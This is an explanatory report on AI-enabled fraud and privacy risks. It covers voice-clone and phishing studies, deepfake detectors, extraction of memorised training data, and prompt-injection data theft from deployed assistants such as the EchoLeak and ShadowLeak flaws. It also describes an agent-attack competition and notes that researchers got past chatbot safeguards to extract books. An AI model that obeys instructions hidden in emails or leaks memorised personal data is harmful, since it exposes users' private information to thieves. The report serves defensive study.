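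In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used the opening lines of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams to make the test more like a real fraud. Twenty-two participants heard 16 clips, half from synthetic voices and half from people reading the same words. They got 37.5% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Most participants mistook six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for synthetic, possibly because the researchers had written hesitations into the script, and a person reading "um" from a page can sound false. With only two human speakers, two synthetic voices and no clones, the study is too small to show that scam scripts confuse people more than other speech does.

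### Whether people do what the caller asks

People can suspect that a voice is fake and still comply, so compliance matters as well as detection. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested vishing, or phishing by phone, by having an automated system call 240 paid volunteers. Each volunteer played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls. Two were harmless, but in the third the caller tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number, all made up for the experiment. The volunteers did not know that the callers were machines.

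Just over half of the volunteers, 124 people, disclosed the information. Whether they did depended strongly on what the researchers had told them beforehand. Of the 60 volunteers told only to be professional, 77% disclosed it. The researchers told another 60 that criminals had already tricked the company by phone and that protecting its information was part of their job, and 33% of this group disclosed it. The warning cut the disclosure rate by more than half, a much larger effect than anyone has achieved by training people to recognize cloned voices by ear.

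Afterwards the researchers revealed that the callers were automated, and 82% of the volunteers said they had noticed this at once or after a few exchanges. People often overestimate in hindsight what they knew at the time. But if these answers are right, at least 81 of the 240 volunteers both noticed that the caller was automated and gave up the secret. Some of them may have noticed only in a later call. Many honest companies use automated callers, so a synthetic voice doesn't show that the caller is a fraud.

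Volunteers could keep the secret without detecting the deception. Of the 116 who withheld it, 48 put the caller off, for instance by asking for an email or offering to pass the call to a colleague. This works equally well against a clone, a generic synthetic voice and a human con artist.

The experiment had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether the machine did better or worse than a person would have. The volunteers had nothing of their own to lose, and their role was to be helpful on the phone. Figueiredo and colleagues say that the percentages don't carry over directly to real life. The large difference between the warned and unwarned groups is probably more reliable than the 52%, although the researchers ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random.

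Email is easier to test because researchers can count clicks. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California who had agreed to take part in a study about email. Twelve of them (11%) clicked a link. With so few clicks, the true rate for similar volunteers could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The link led to an explanation of the study, so the experiment didn't measure how many volunteers would have gone on to type in a password. Heiding and Lermen point out that the volunteers may have been unusually careful because they knew about the study.

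No volunteer received an email written by a person, so the 11% figure does not show whether AI made any difference. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an earlier experiment that did make that comparison. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient. In the experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% in a control group. The two studies used different emails and recruited different people, so the gap between 54% and 11% does not show that older people are harder to fool.

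*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with human operators in romance-baiting, a scam in which a criminal builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed to be human, though one was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more, and several described it as a good listener.

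In a group of 22, that gap is about ten people against four. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, doing this as part of their normal work, and a professional fraudster would probably have done better. The two kinds of partner also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some participants may have had more use for the second. Installing a free app is also a much smaller favour than sending money. The experiment does show that a language model can keep up a false identity for a week with people who are paying attention to it. This matters because labour is the main expense in such a fraud.

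Figueiredo's callers used ready-made voices, and the other experiments used only text. None tested whether people obey a clone of somebody they know, so evidence on that has to come from real cases, such as that of the finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

### Automatic detectors

Software does better than people in some tests and no better than guessing in others. Müller and Choong ran their own detector alongside the human players, and it was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 69% for the players. It did worst on two modern types of speech generator, with about 84% accuracy on each. Its training data included public collections, and the game's clips also came from public collections, so they may have been easier for it than a stranger's recording would be. Müller works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic speech.

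Researchers compare detectors through a series of public contests called ASVspoof. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth. The organisers collected the speech and the fakes from many contributors, who tested their fakes on stand-in detectors before submitting them. These fakes made the organisers' baseline systems much less accurate, but the contestants' systems did substantially better. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) reports that the training data contained fakes from eight speech generators and that the final test covered 16 kinds of attack. The organisers also compressed the recordings, as phone networks and storage systems do. ASVspoof 5 is therefore harder and more realistic than its predecessors, but the fakes still come from participants in a research project.

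*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online. The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of a detection service, covering 88 websites and 52 languages. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of the best freely available detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, which took them most or all of the way to guessing. Commercial detectors and detectors given further training on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts. Those analysts are specialists who can take their time over a file, so their success doesn't contradict the poor results of ordinary listeners.

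Newer results for free detectors are no better. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 downloadable systems scored between 48% and 63% on a test with equal numbers of real and fake clips. One of them labelled every clip as fake. The paper promotes a company's own product, which gives the company a reason to make the free alternatives look bad, but the scores agree with *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. The paper plausibly attributes the low scores to old training data. Most free detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of fakes made by speech systems from 2018 or earlier, and today's voice cloning works differently.

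This problem will probably recur, because each new generator can leave traces that no detector has been trained on. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that even *Deepfake-Eval-2024* contains nothing from the speech systems of 2024 and 2025. It adds that most detectors need the complete recording before they can classify it. During a phone call, that result may come too late to stop a clerk from sending money.

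Scam text is even harder to detect, because a fraudster's messages may contain nothing objectionable. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 generated romance-baiting conversations, covering the stages before money came up. The filters flagged at most 18.8% of them, and always for the wrong reason. One filter, for example, labeled a friendly joke about somebody's awkwardness as harassment.

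### One synthetic call in ten thousand

Detection tests usually contain about as many fakes as real recordings, but fakes are rare on real phone lines, so most alarms there can be false even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a bank screens a million calls, one in 10,000 of them is synthetic, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of both synthetic and genuine calls. The detector catches 95 of the 100 synthetic calls, but it also flags about 50,000 of the 999,900 genuine ones. Only about one alarm in 500 is correct, and staff who investigate them will soon stop taking them seriously.

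Even a detector that was right 99.9% of the time, far better than any result above, would still raise about 1,000 false alarms while catching practically all 100 synthetic calls. Barrington and colleagues make the more general point that a detector for live calls would need extremely high accuracy to avoid false alarms and a false sense of security.

The same arithmetic shows why listening tests are a poor guide to behaviour on the phone. If the bank's staff were as accurate as Barrington's listeners, they would catch 61 of the 100 synthetic calls but doubt about 326,000 genuine customers, roughly a third of callers. The listeners were that suspicious because they knew some of the voices were fake. Bank staff expect real customers, so they would raise far fewer false alarms and presumably miss more of the clones.

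Defenders reply that nobody has to act on a detector alone. The bank could run it only on calls that are risky for some other reason. Suppose 10,000 of the million callers ask to pay somebody new, and all 100 synthetic calls are among them. The 95% detector still catches 95 of these but raises only 495 false alarms, so about one alarm in six is correct. Instead of refusing the payment, the bank can call the customer back on the number it has on file. Making 590 of these calls is manageable, unlike the 50,000 it would need if it screened every caller.

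This is a good reply, but it depends on the fraud appearing in the calls that the bank has picked out. A criminal who uses the first call only to change the customer's phone number would avoid the detector and also receive the bank's return call. Müller and Choong propose another combination, having people review the recordings that the software is unsure about, since humans and detectors tend to make different mistakes. Tang and Groh suggest training software on listeners' judgements, so that it could flag a clone that passes a bank's voice check but would sound like a stranger to most people. Neither paper tests its proposal on real calls.

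Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would not reliably identify fraud. It would miss a con artist who used his own voice on the phone. Lavan and colleagues also note that some people who have lost their voice speak through a clone of it, and a bank that blocked every synthetic caller would lock them out of their accounts.

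## Measurements of training data that models repeat

When a chatbot gives a phone number for a named person, it may be repeating its training data or making the number up. Only a repeated number is a leak, but the two look the same. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) collected an average of 1,632 different email addresses per run from GPT-Neo 1.3B, an early open model, but only 27 matched addresses in a large set of real emails from its training data. Some of the others may have been real addresses from elsewhere in the data, but counting every string shaped like an address would have greatly exaggerated the leak.

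### Telling memory from a guess

The longer an exact match is, the less likely it is to be a coincidence. Researchers measure length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. To choose that number, the researchers compared large training collections with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, the longest overlap was 25 tokens, which they doubled to be safe.

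A phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, so researchers have to look it up in the training data. They can do this for research models such as GPT-Neo and Pythia, whose developers published their training data. Most companies keep theirs secret, so Nasr and colleagues assembled nine terabytes of public text as a substitute. When they searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 on the web but only 70 in their collection, so counts made with such a substitute are minimums.

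Researchers also run the same test on text that the model cannot have memorised. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested books published after the models' training had ended. No passage came close to their threshold for memorisation except famous quotations and standard copyright notices, which appear in many other places.

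### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, were the first to extract training passages from a large general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated 600,000 texts, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that 604 were. The one-in-three success rate measures how well they picked candidates. The 604 were about 0.1% of all the generated texts, though inspecting more would surely have turned up others. Most of the passages were harmless, such as news stories and software licences, but 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals.

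Three years later, Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. At first, only 0.02% of its output belonged to memorised passages, less than for any of the open models they tested. They then found an unusual kind of request that made it stop writing like a chatbot, and used it to collect more than 10,000 different training passages for $200. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9% contained real ones. That percentage applies only to outputs from the attack, not to ordinary conversations.

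The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw in August 2023, waited 90 days before publishing, and thanked the company for working with them to mitigate it. However, blocking one kind of request does not necessarily remove memorised text from the model. When the researchers gave the chat model the beginnings of passages it had already output, it completed only 3.5% of them, while a related model with less chat training completed 75%. Chat training had made the passages harder to extract without erasing them, so a company that tests only its finished chatbot may wrongly conclude that it memorised very little.

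### What repeated queries add

The standard test for memorisation gives a model the first part of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the exact next 50 tokens. The model picks its likeliest token at every step, so it always gives the same answer. But deployed models usually choose partly at random, and a user can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore proposed measuring the probability that a passage appears. If one query returns it with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent queries is

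1 − (1 − p)^n

If one query produces a passage with probability p, then n queries all fail to produce it with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A tester chooses a number of queries and an acceptable risk, and counts the passage as extractable if its chance of appearing at least once in those queries exceeds that risk. A tester with access to the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token can multiply them to calculate p in one pass, without running thousands of queries.

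| Chance per query | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a model has a 0.1% chance of outputting a particular phone number each time it is queried, one query will almost certainly not reveal the number, but a thousand probably will. Hayes and colleagues measured the effect of repeated queries using 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which a US regulator published while investigating the energy company. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the passages in the standard test and up to 9.04% with unlimited queries. With 500,000 queries, 4.4% of the training passages would have had at least a 90% chance of being reproduced, compared with 0.3% of emails that were not in the training data, so luck explains only a small part of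 the result.

The standard test overstates the risk from somebody who asks only a few times. It counts a passage as extracted if it is the model's most likely answer, even when that answer rarely appears in normal use. Hayes and colleagues found that a user of Pythia 2.8B would need more than 17 queries per passage to have an even chance of extracting as many passages as the standard test does. Limiting the number of queries is therefore a useful defence, though an attacker with many accounts could weaken it. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy audits, includes the repeated-query measure.

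For rare personal data, the formula gives the chance that the right number appears, but a criminal also has to recognise it among hundreds of wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues point out that this is often possible, because a card or phone number can be checked by means outside the model. A more serious obstacle is that the test supplies the exact words that came before the number in the training data, which a criminal seldom has. Carlini and colleagues extracted 273 passages by starting GPT-2 with short snippets of web text. None of these passages reliably reappeared from the same snippet, but nearly all did when the researchers supplied everything that preceded the passage.

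### Books and the trouble with averages

Books are convenient for studying memorisation because researchers can compare a model's output with the full text. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books, counting a passage as extractable if a model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it per query. Most models had memorised little of most books. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages from the collection that the books came from, but it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Passages it had at least a 50% chance of producing covered 43% of *Harry Potter*. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, no model exceeded 0.4%. An individual author can therefore learn very little from a low average, and the same would apply to somebody whose address is in the training data.

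Those were open models without the safeguards of a commercial chatbot. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. The best run for each recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers first had to get past the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

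Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies in September 2025. By the end of November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application, but in December the method still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now old, and extracting a bestseller, which many websites quote, is a poor guide to whether a model would repeat a private person's address. The finding that refusals and filters did not reliably block memorised text does carry over.

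### Names, addresses and phone numbers

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to reports of leaked personal data. Luo and colleagues tested models in 32 languages by supplying the text that came before an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses, mostly where the preceding text already contained much of the address, such as the owner's name. Many of the phone numbers it got right followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers excluded such cases, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

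Makhlouf and colleagues count a correctly guessed email address as a leak because it exposes a real person's contact details, just as a memorized one would. That is reasonable from that person's point of view. But a criminal who knows that a firm's addresses follow the pattern firstname.lastname can work them out without a language model, so the leak adds little danger.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, addressed this objection with larger and newer models. They removed Enron addresses that followed any of six common patterns, then gave the models the names of 200 of the remaining owners and asked for their addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, produced 31. The researchers then trained it further by rewarding correct answers to factual questions that contained no email addresses, and it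 produced 74. No model produced any of the 100 invented addresses that the researchers included as a control.

These controls are weaker than they look. The invented addresses ended in arbitrary two-digit numbers, which makes them harder to guess than a real address built from a nickname or an initial. The researchers also reported whichever version of each model leaked most during the extra training, which exaggerates the gain. A separate test is more convincing because it supplied no names. When asked to list addresses, DeepSeek gave 50 real ones before the extra training and 83 afterwards, and about 82% of its answers were real both times. Pattern-matching can hardly explain that. Large models do seem to memorise some addresses, and Luo's smaller models seem to have memorised very few.

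The extra training hardly changed the models' reasoning scores, and DeepSeek refused as often as before, so the usual pre-release checks would have missed the change. A company that adapts an open model for its own assistant should therefore repeat its privacy tests after training, even if the new training data is harmless. It is unknown whether the result extends beyond one company's old email addresses.

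Other figures are harder to interpret. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026), Llama 3.2 gave a precise birthday every time the researchers asked for one, and a consistent email or home address more than half the time. A precise birthday is weak evidence that the model memorized it, since a model that guesses a birthday also gives an exact date.

### Why repetition raises the risk

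Each time a passage appears in training, the model's parameters shift slightly to make that passage more likely. Small shifts can greatly increase the probability of a whole passage because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens an 87% chance, the full passage has a chance of about 0.1%. Raising each token's chance to 95% increases that to 7.7%, about eighty times as much.

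Across all their runs on seven small, older models, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered three of the 1,806 real email addresses that appeared once in the training data (0.2%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times (26.9%). The rate barely changed up to 13 appearances and then rose steeply. An address can appear that often without being well known, for example when it is part of an email signature that every reply copies.

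A model can memorise repeated text even when all the copies are in one document. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2 on web addresses that appeared many times in a single document. The largest version reproduced every address that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none under the same conditions. Larger models generally memorise more, so results from small models probably understate the risk from today's largest ones.

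Repetition can greatly raise the average risk that a model will reveal personal data, but it is a poor guide to what will happen to any one person's data. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), the number of times a detail appeared in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model output it. That experiment fine-tuned a small model on a specialised dataset, so its result isn't directly comparable with Makhlouf's. But even there, nearly three quarters of the most repeated addresses never appeared in the output.

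These measurements complement Kalai and colleagues' theory of hallucination, in which models get facts wrong when the training data states them only once. If someone's phone number appears on a single web page, a model is more likely to invent a wrong number for them than to reveal the real one.

### Removing copies and filtering text

If repetition in the training data is the problem, developers can remove duplicates before training. Most already do, but they usually delete only whole documents or paragraphs that match, so a signature that appears under a hundred different emails remains. Nasr and colleagues compared Pythia models trained with and without this kind of removal. For the smaller model, it reduced the estimated number of memorised passages by 5%, from about 4.4 million to 4.1 million. For the larger one, the estimate stayed at about 6.8 million. Both models trained on the cleaned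 data repeated training text slightly more often than the uncleaned ones. Removing duplicates passage by passage might work better.

Developers can also remove personal details from training data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) presents improved detectors for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. These detectors work because such details have a regular format, which a sentence about somebody's illness lacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that some private data will always slip through.

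An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. It can block long passages that match known text, but it has much less information for judging a phone number. The number may belong to a pharmacy's customer-service desk or to a private person, and the filter should allow only the pharmacy's. Blocking every phone number would stop the assistant from giving users the numbers of businesses. Filters also don't protect open models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without them.

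### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one training example. During training, the developer caps each example's influence on the parameters and adds random noise to hide what remains. To state the guarantee, take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For any set of possible resulting models S,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

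The developer chooses ε and δ, and smaller values give stronger privacy. When both are tiny, the model would have been much the same without any given training example, so it can't reveal much that only that example contained.

Repetition weakens this guarantee too. For a detail that appears in k examples, the limit rises from e^ε to roughly e^(kε). When ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 for one copy and 22,000 for ten, which offers almost no protection. Carlini and colleagues noted this problem for web data, where one person's contact details may appear on several pages. Differential privacy therefore works best on thoroughly deduplicated data.

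*VaultGemma* (2025) shows that differential privacy can work for a whole language model. Google used it from the start of training to build this open model with a billion parameters. Some developers apply differential privacy only in later training, on a customer's own data. *VaultGemma* warns that this can create a false sense of security, because it leaves the original training data unprotected.

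Training with differential privacy also makes the model less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measures the average percentage of factual claims that are correct in text from VaultGemma and from Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On three sets of topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, 39.5% and 22.0%, while Gemma 3 scored 51.9%, 50.4% and 26.6%. On the second set, which covered science, VaultGemma scored only slightly higher than the largest GPT-2 (39.1%).

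Privacy training probably doesn't account for the whole gap, since Google trained VaultGemma on the data mixture of the older Gemma 2. But some loss is expected, because a method that stops a model from learning a private phone number from one page also stops it from learning a bank's web address from one page. The model then has to guess more often, and hallucination squatting depends on such guesses. A bank could reduce this conflict between privacy and accuracy by having its assistant look up public facts instead of recalling them.

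### Memorised data and identity theft

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, warns that leaked personal data could lead to identity theft. The experiments above can't show whether such harm has happened, because they end with the model's output. The case of the Spanish engineer comes closest, but nobody knows whether his number came from training data.

Tracing an identity theft to memorised data would be difficult. Most training text comes from the public web, so a thief could have copied the victim's details from the original page, and a lender who receives a false application can't see where the details came from. Proof would require information that was available nowhere else, or a planted fake record that later turned up in a fraud.

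Memorised data would be most useful to an attacker after the original had disappeared. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 could still reproduce text whose owners had since taken it off the web. Someone who deletes a web page containing their address can't delete the address from a model that has memorised it, and if the model is open, its developer can't recall copies of the model already downloaded.

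## Data theft through deployed assistants

A thief who exploits an assistant connected to a mailbox can steal data the model never memorised, such as a bank statement that arrived this morning. The thief needs only a way to pass instructions to the assistant and a way to receive the result.

### Three conditions for a theft

Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", names three conditions that together make data theft possible in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The assistant can read private data, it reads text that a stranger could have written, and it can send information to the outside world. An assistant that manages email usually meets all three, because it reads confidential messages, receives mail from anyone who knows the address, and sends replies.

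Text from strangers is dangerous because a language model receives the user's request, the company's rules and a stranger's email as one long sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably identify which parts it should follow. A developer can tell the model to ignore instructions in emails, and this helps, but a malicious instruction can be phrased in endless ways, and nobody can check them all in advance.

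Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft. The letting agency's assistant, for example, can open tenants' identity documents. If the agency moves those documents out of the assistant's reach, a malicious email may still mislead the assistant, but it will have nothing worth stealing. If the assistant reads only what the agency's own staff have written, an outsider can't instruct it. If it can't send anything outside the agency, it may obey the email and collect every passport scan, but the thief receives nothing.

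Each of these changes also removes something useful. An assistant that can't read tenants' emails can't answer them, and one that can't open their files can't check a tenancy date. Stopping data from leaving often removes the least, and software companies have usually chosen to do that. Willison lists 14 earlier flaws of this kind in products such as ChatGPT, Slack and Google Bard, dating from April 2023 to February 2025. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the route the data took, but the models could still follow instructions in a stranger's text.

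However, finding every route by which data can leave is hard. Any request to an outside web server can carry data, even a request for a picture. Text written by strangers also reaches assistants by unexpected routes. For example, the coding assistants in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* followed instructions planted in look-alike repositories.

A public chatbot can meet all three conditions in a single conversation. If a clinic's chatbot can open every patient's record, a stranger can type instructions to it and receive private data in its replies. The clinic can't remove the user's messages or the chatbot's replies, so it has to limit the data the chatbot can reach. It is safest to have ordinary software, not the model, restrict the chatbot to the records of the patient who has logged in.

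### Flaws that researchers found and companies fixed

The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Ravia (2025) presented it for the research group Aim Labs in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. An outsider could exploit the flaw by sending an employee a single email. If the employee later asked Copilot something that led it to retrieve that email, Copilot could send the outsider confidential content from the employee's messages and files. Researchers call the flaw "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

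According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Copilot already restricted outgoing links and had a filter for malicious instructions, but the attack got past both.

A similar flaw affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that spends several minutes gathering material and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware, the security company that found the flaw, explains in *ShadowLeak* that one email could make the agent leak sensitive data from the inbox without the user doing or seeing anything. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in August and acknowledged it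 in early September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had further flaws in 2026. One of them, SearchLeak, required the victim to click a link. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026), written for the security company Varonis, lists emails, meeting details, company files and one-time login codes among the data at risk. The codes are especially useful for identity theft, because a criminal who already has somebody's password may need only the code to get into the account, but they usually expire within minutes, so the criminal would have to act at once. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published its findings in June, and Microsoft's official notice, *CVE-2026-42824*, tells users that they don't need to do anything.

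The newest case closely resembles EchoLeak. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each put work email at risk and began with a message the victim didn't have to open. Microsoft fixed them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which adds that a documented block on outgoing traffic had failed.

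*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team that found both EchoLeak and ReLeak as saying that "too little progress has been made." The team works for Cato Networks, which sells protection against such attacks and so has a reason to be pessimistic. But the facts support the team's view. Sixteen months after the EchoLeak repair, Copilot was still reading strangers' emails alongside private ones, and some routes for sending data out were still open.

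Microsoft took eight months to fix another flaw, CoSnitch, after Varonis reported it in December 2025, according to Notebookcheck. CoSnitch left an entry in Copilot's stored memory that remained after the user changed the password, signed out everywhere and re-enrolled the device. People who suspect a break-in usually take these steps, and they would have wrongly thought they were safe. Users could delete the entry by hand if they knew where to look.

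Official severity scores are a poor guide to these flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft gave SearchLeak only 6.5, citing the click that the attack required, while Varonis called it critical, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). The scores also rate only what an attacker could do, so they don't show whether anyone has tried to exploit a flaw.

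### Demonstrations and victims

None of these flaws has a known victim. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case in which prompt injection caused "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system", but only researchers are known to have extracted data with it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes SearchLeak as a research demonstration. Varonis found no sign that anyone had used CoSnitch, and the researchers who found ReLeak know of no attacks.

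A statement that no attacks are known is more informative when it comes from a company that can check. Microsoft and OpenAI run the servers and can search their own records. A security company that discovers a flaw can't see inside other companies' mailboxes, so its statement carries little weight. A public record of EchoLeak, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none" on the authority of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA recorded that assessment three days after the public disclosure, which left any victim little time to notice and report a loss.

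Victims would also be unlikely to notice some thefts. With ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers without passing through the victim's computer or the employer's network, so the employer's security software could not inspect it. If somebody had used the stolen data to open a bank account months later, the victim would have had no reason to suspect a chatbot. Criminals may well not have exploited these flaws, since ordinary phishing is easier, but the lack of reported victims is only weak evidence of that.

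A thief can also bypass the model. To open a mailbox, an assistant needs a credential, usually a digital token that the mail service accepts in place of a password. Anyone who steals the token can read the mailbox directly, and the mail service may be unable to distinguish this from the assistant's own access. Defences against prompt injection don't prevent such theft. Tokens are safer if they give as little access as possible and expire soon.

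### A competition to break agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that, unlike these demonstrations, counted failed attacks as well as successful ones. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The agents worked in 44 realistic settings with simulated tools, so no real data was at risk. In each setting, attackers had to make the agent commit a specific violation, such as disclosing another patient's medical records.

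The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of violation the organisers tested. Some successes, such as getting an agent to produce banned content or buy something it shouldn't, didn't involve theft.

Attackers who tried to breach confidentiality by typing requests directly to the agent succeeded in 7.8% of sessions. Those who placed instructions in material the agent would read, as in EchoLeak, succeeded in 29.8%. The participants chose their own targets and methods, so the two groups of sessions may differ in other ways. Still, the gap suggests that a company that tests its assistant only by chatting with it will miss the more serious weakness.

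Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on the others too, so a criminal could develop an attack on one company's model and use it against another's. More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but it was not correspondingly better at resisting attacks. All these models are now old, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

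After the competition, the organisers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. The competition and the replay together produced very different figures for much the same agents:

| What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes as a share of all attempts | about 3.4% |
| Successes as a share of all sessions | 12.7% |
| Successes as a share of sessions with instructions in material the agent read | 27.1% |
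| Share of violations achieved with one selected attack | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| Share of violations achieved with ten selected attacks | nearly 100% for most models |

The first figure is lower than the second probably because a session could contain several attempts. The last two are much higher because the organisers had already discarded the attacks that didn't work. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once only 29% of the time. An attacker who has bought or copied proven attacks is therefore far more likely to succeed than one starting from nothing.

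### What a published rate leaves out

AI companies publish their own prompt-injection rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. To compare two of these rates, a reader needs to know at least how many attempts the attacker had and whether the company's safeguards were on.

Suppose a model obeys 10% of malicious instructions, and a filter stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The company can truthfully publish a success rate for attacks of 10% with the filter off or 1% with it on. If the attacker gets a hundred independent attempts with the filter on, the chance of at least one success is 63%. A rival that publishes 5% could have a better or a worse model, and nobody could tell which without knowing the test conditions.

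The rate with safeguards on is more relevant to someone who uses the company's own assistant, which includes the filter. The rate without them matters more to a developer who builds a new product on the bare model and may not get the filter. In both cases, the rate after many attempts is more realistic than the rate after one, because a criminal can easily send another email.

If a company trains its model to resist a fixed list of known attacks, the success rate of those attacks will fall faster than the model's real risk. The competition's participants were harder to prepare for because they saw at once whether an attack had worked and could adjust the next one. The organisers planned to keep their replay test private, partly so that developers couldn't tune their models to it.

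### Defences and what they cost

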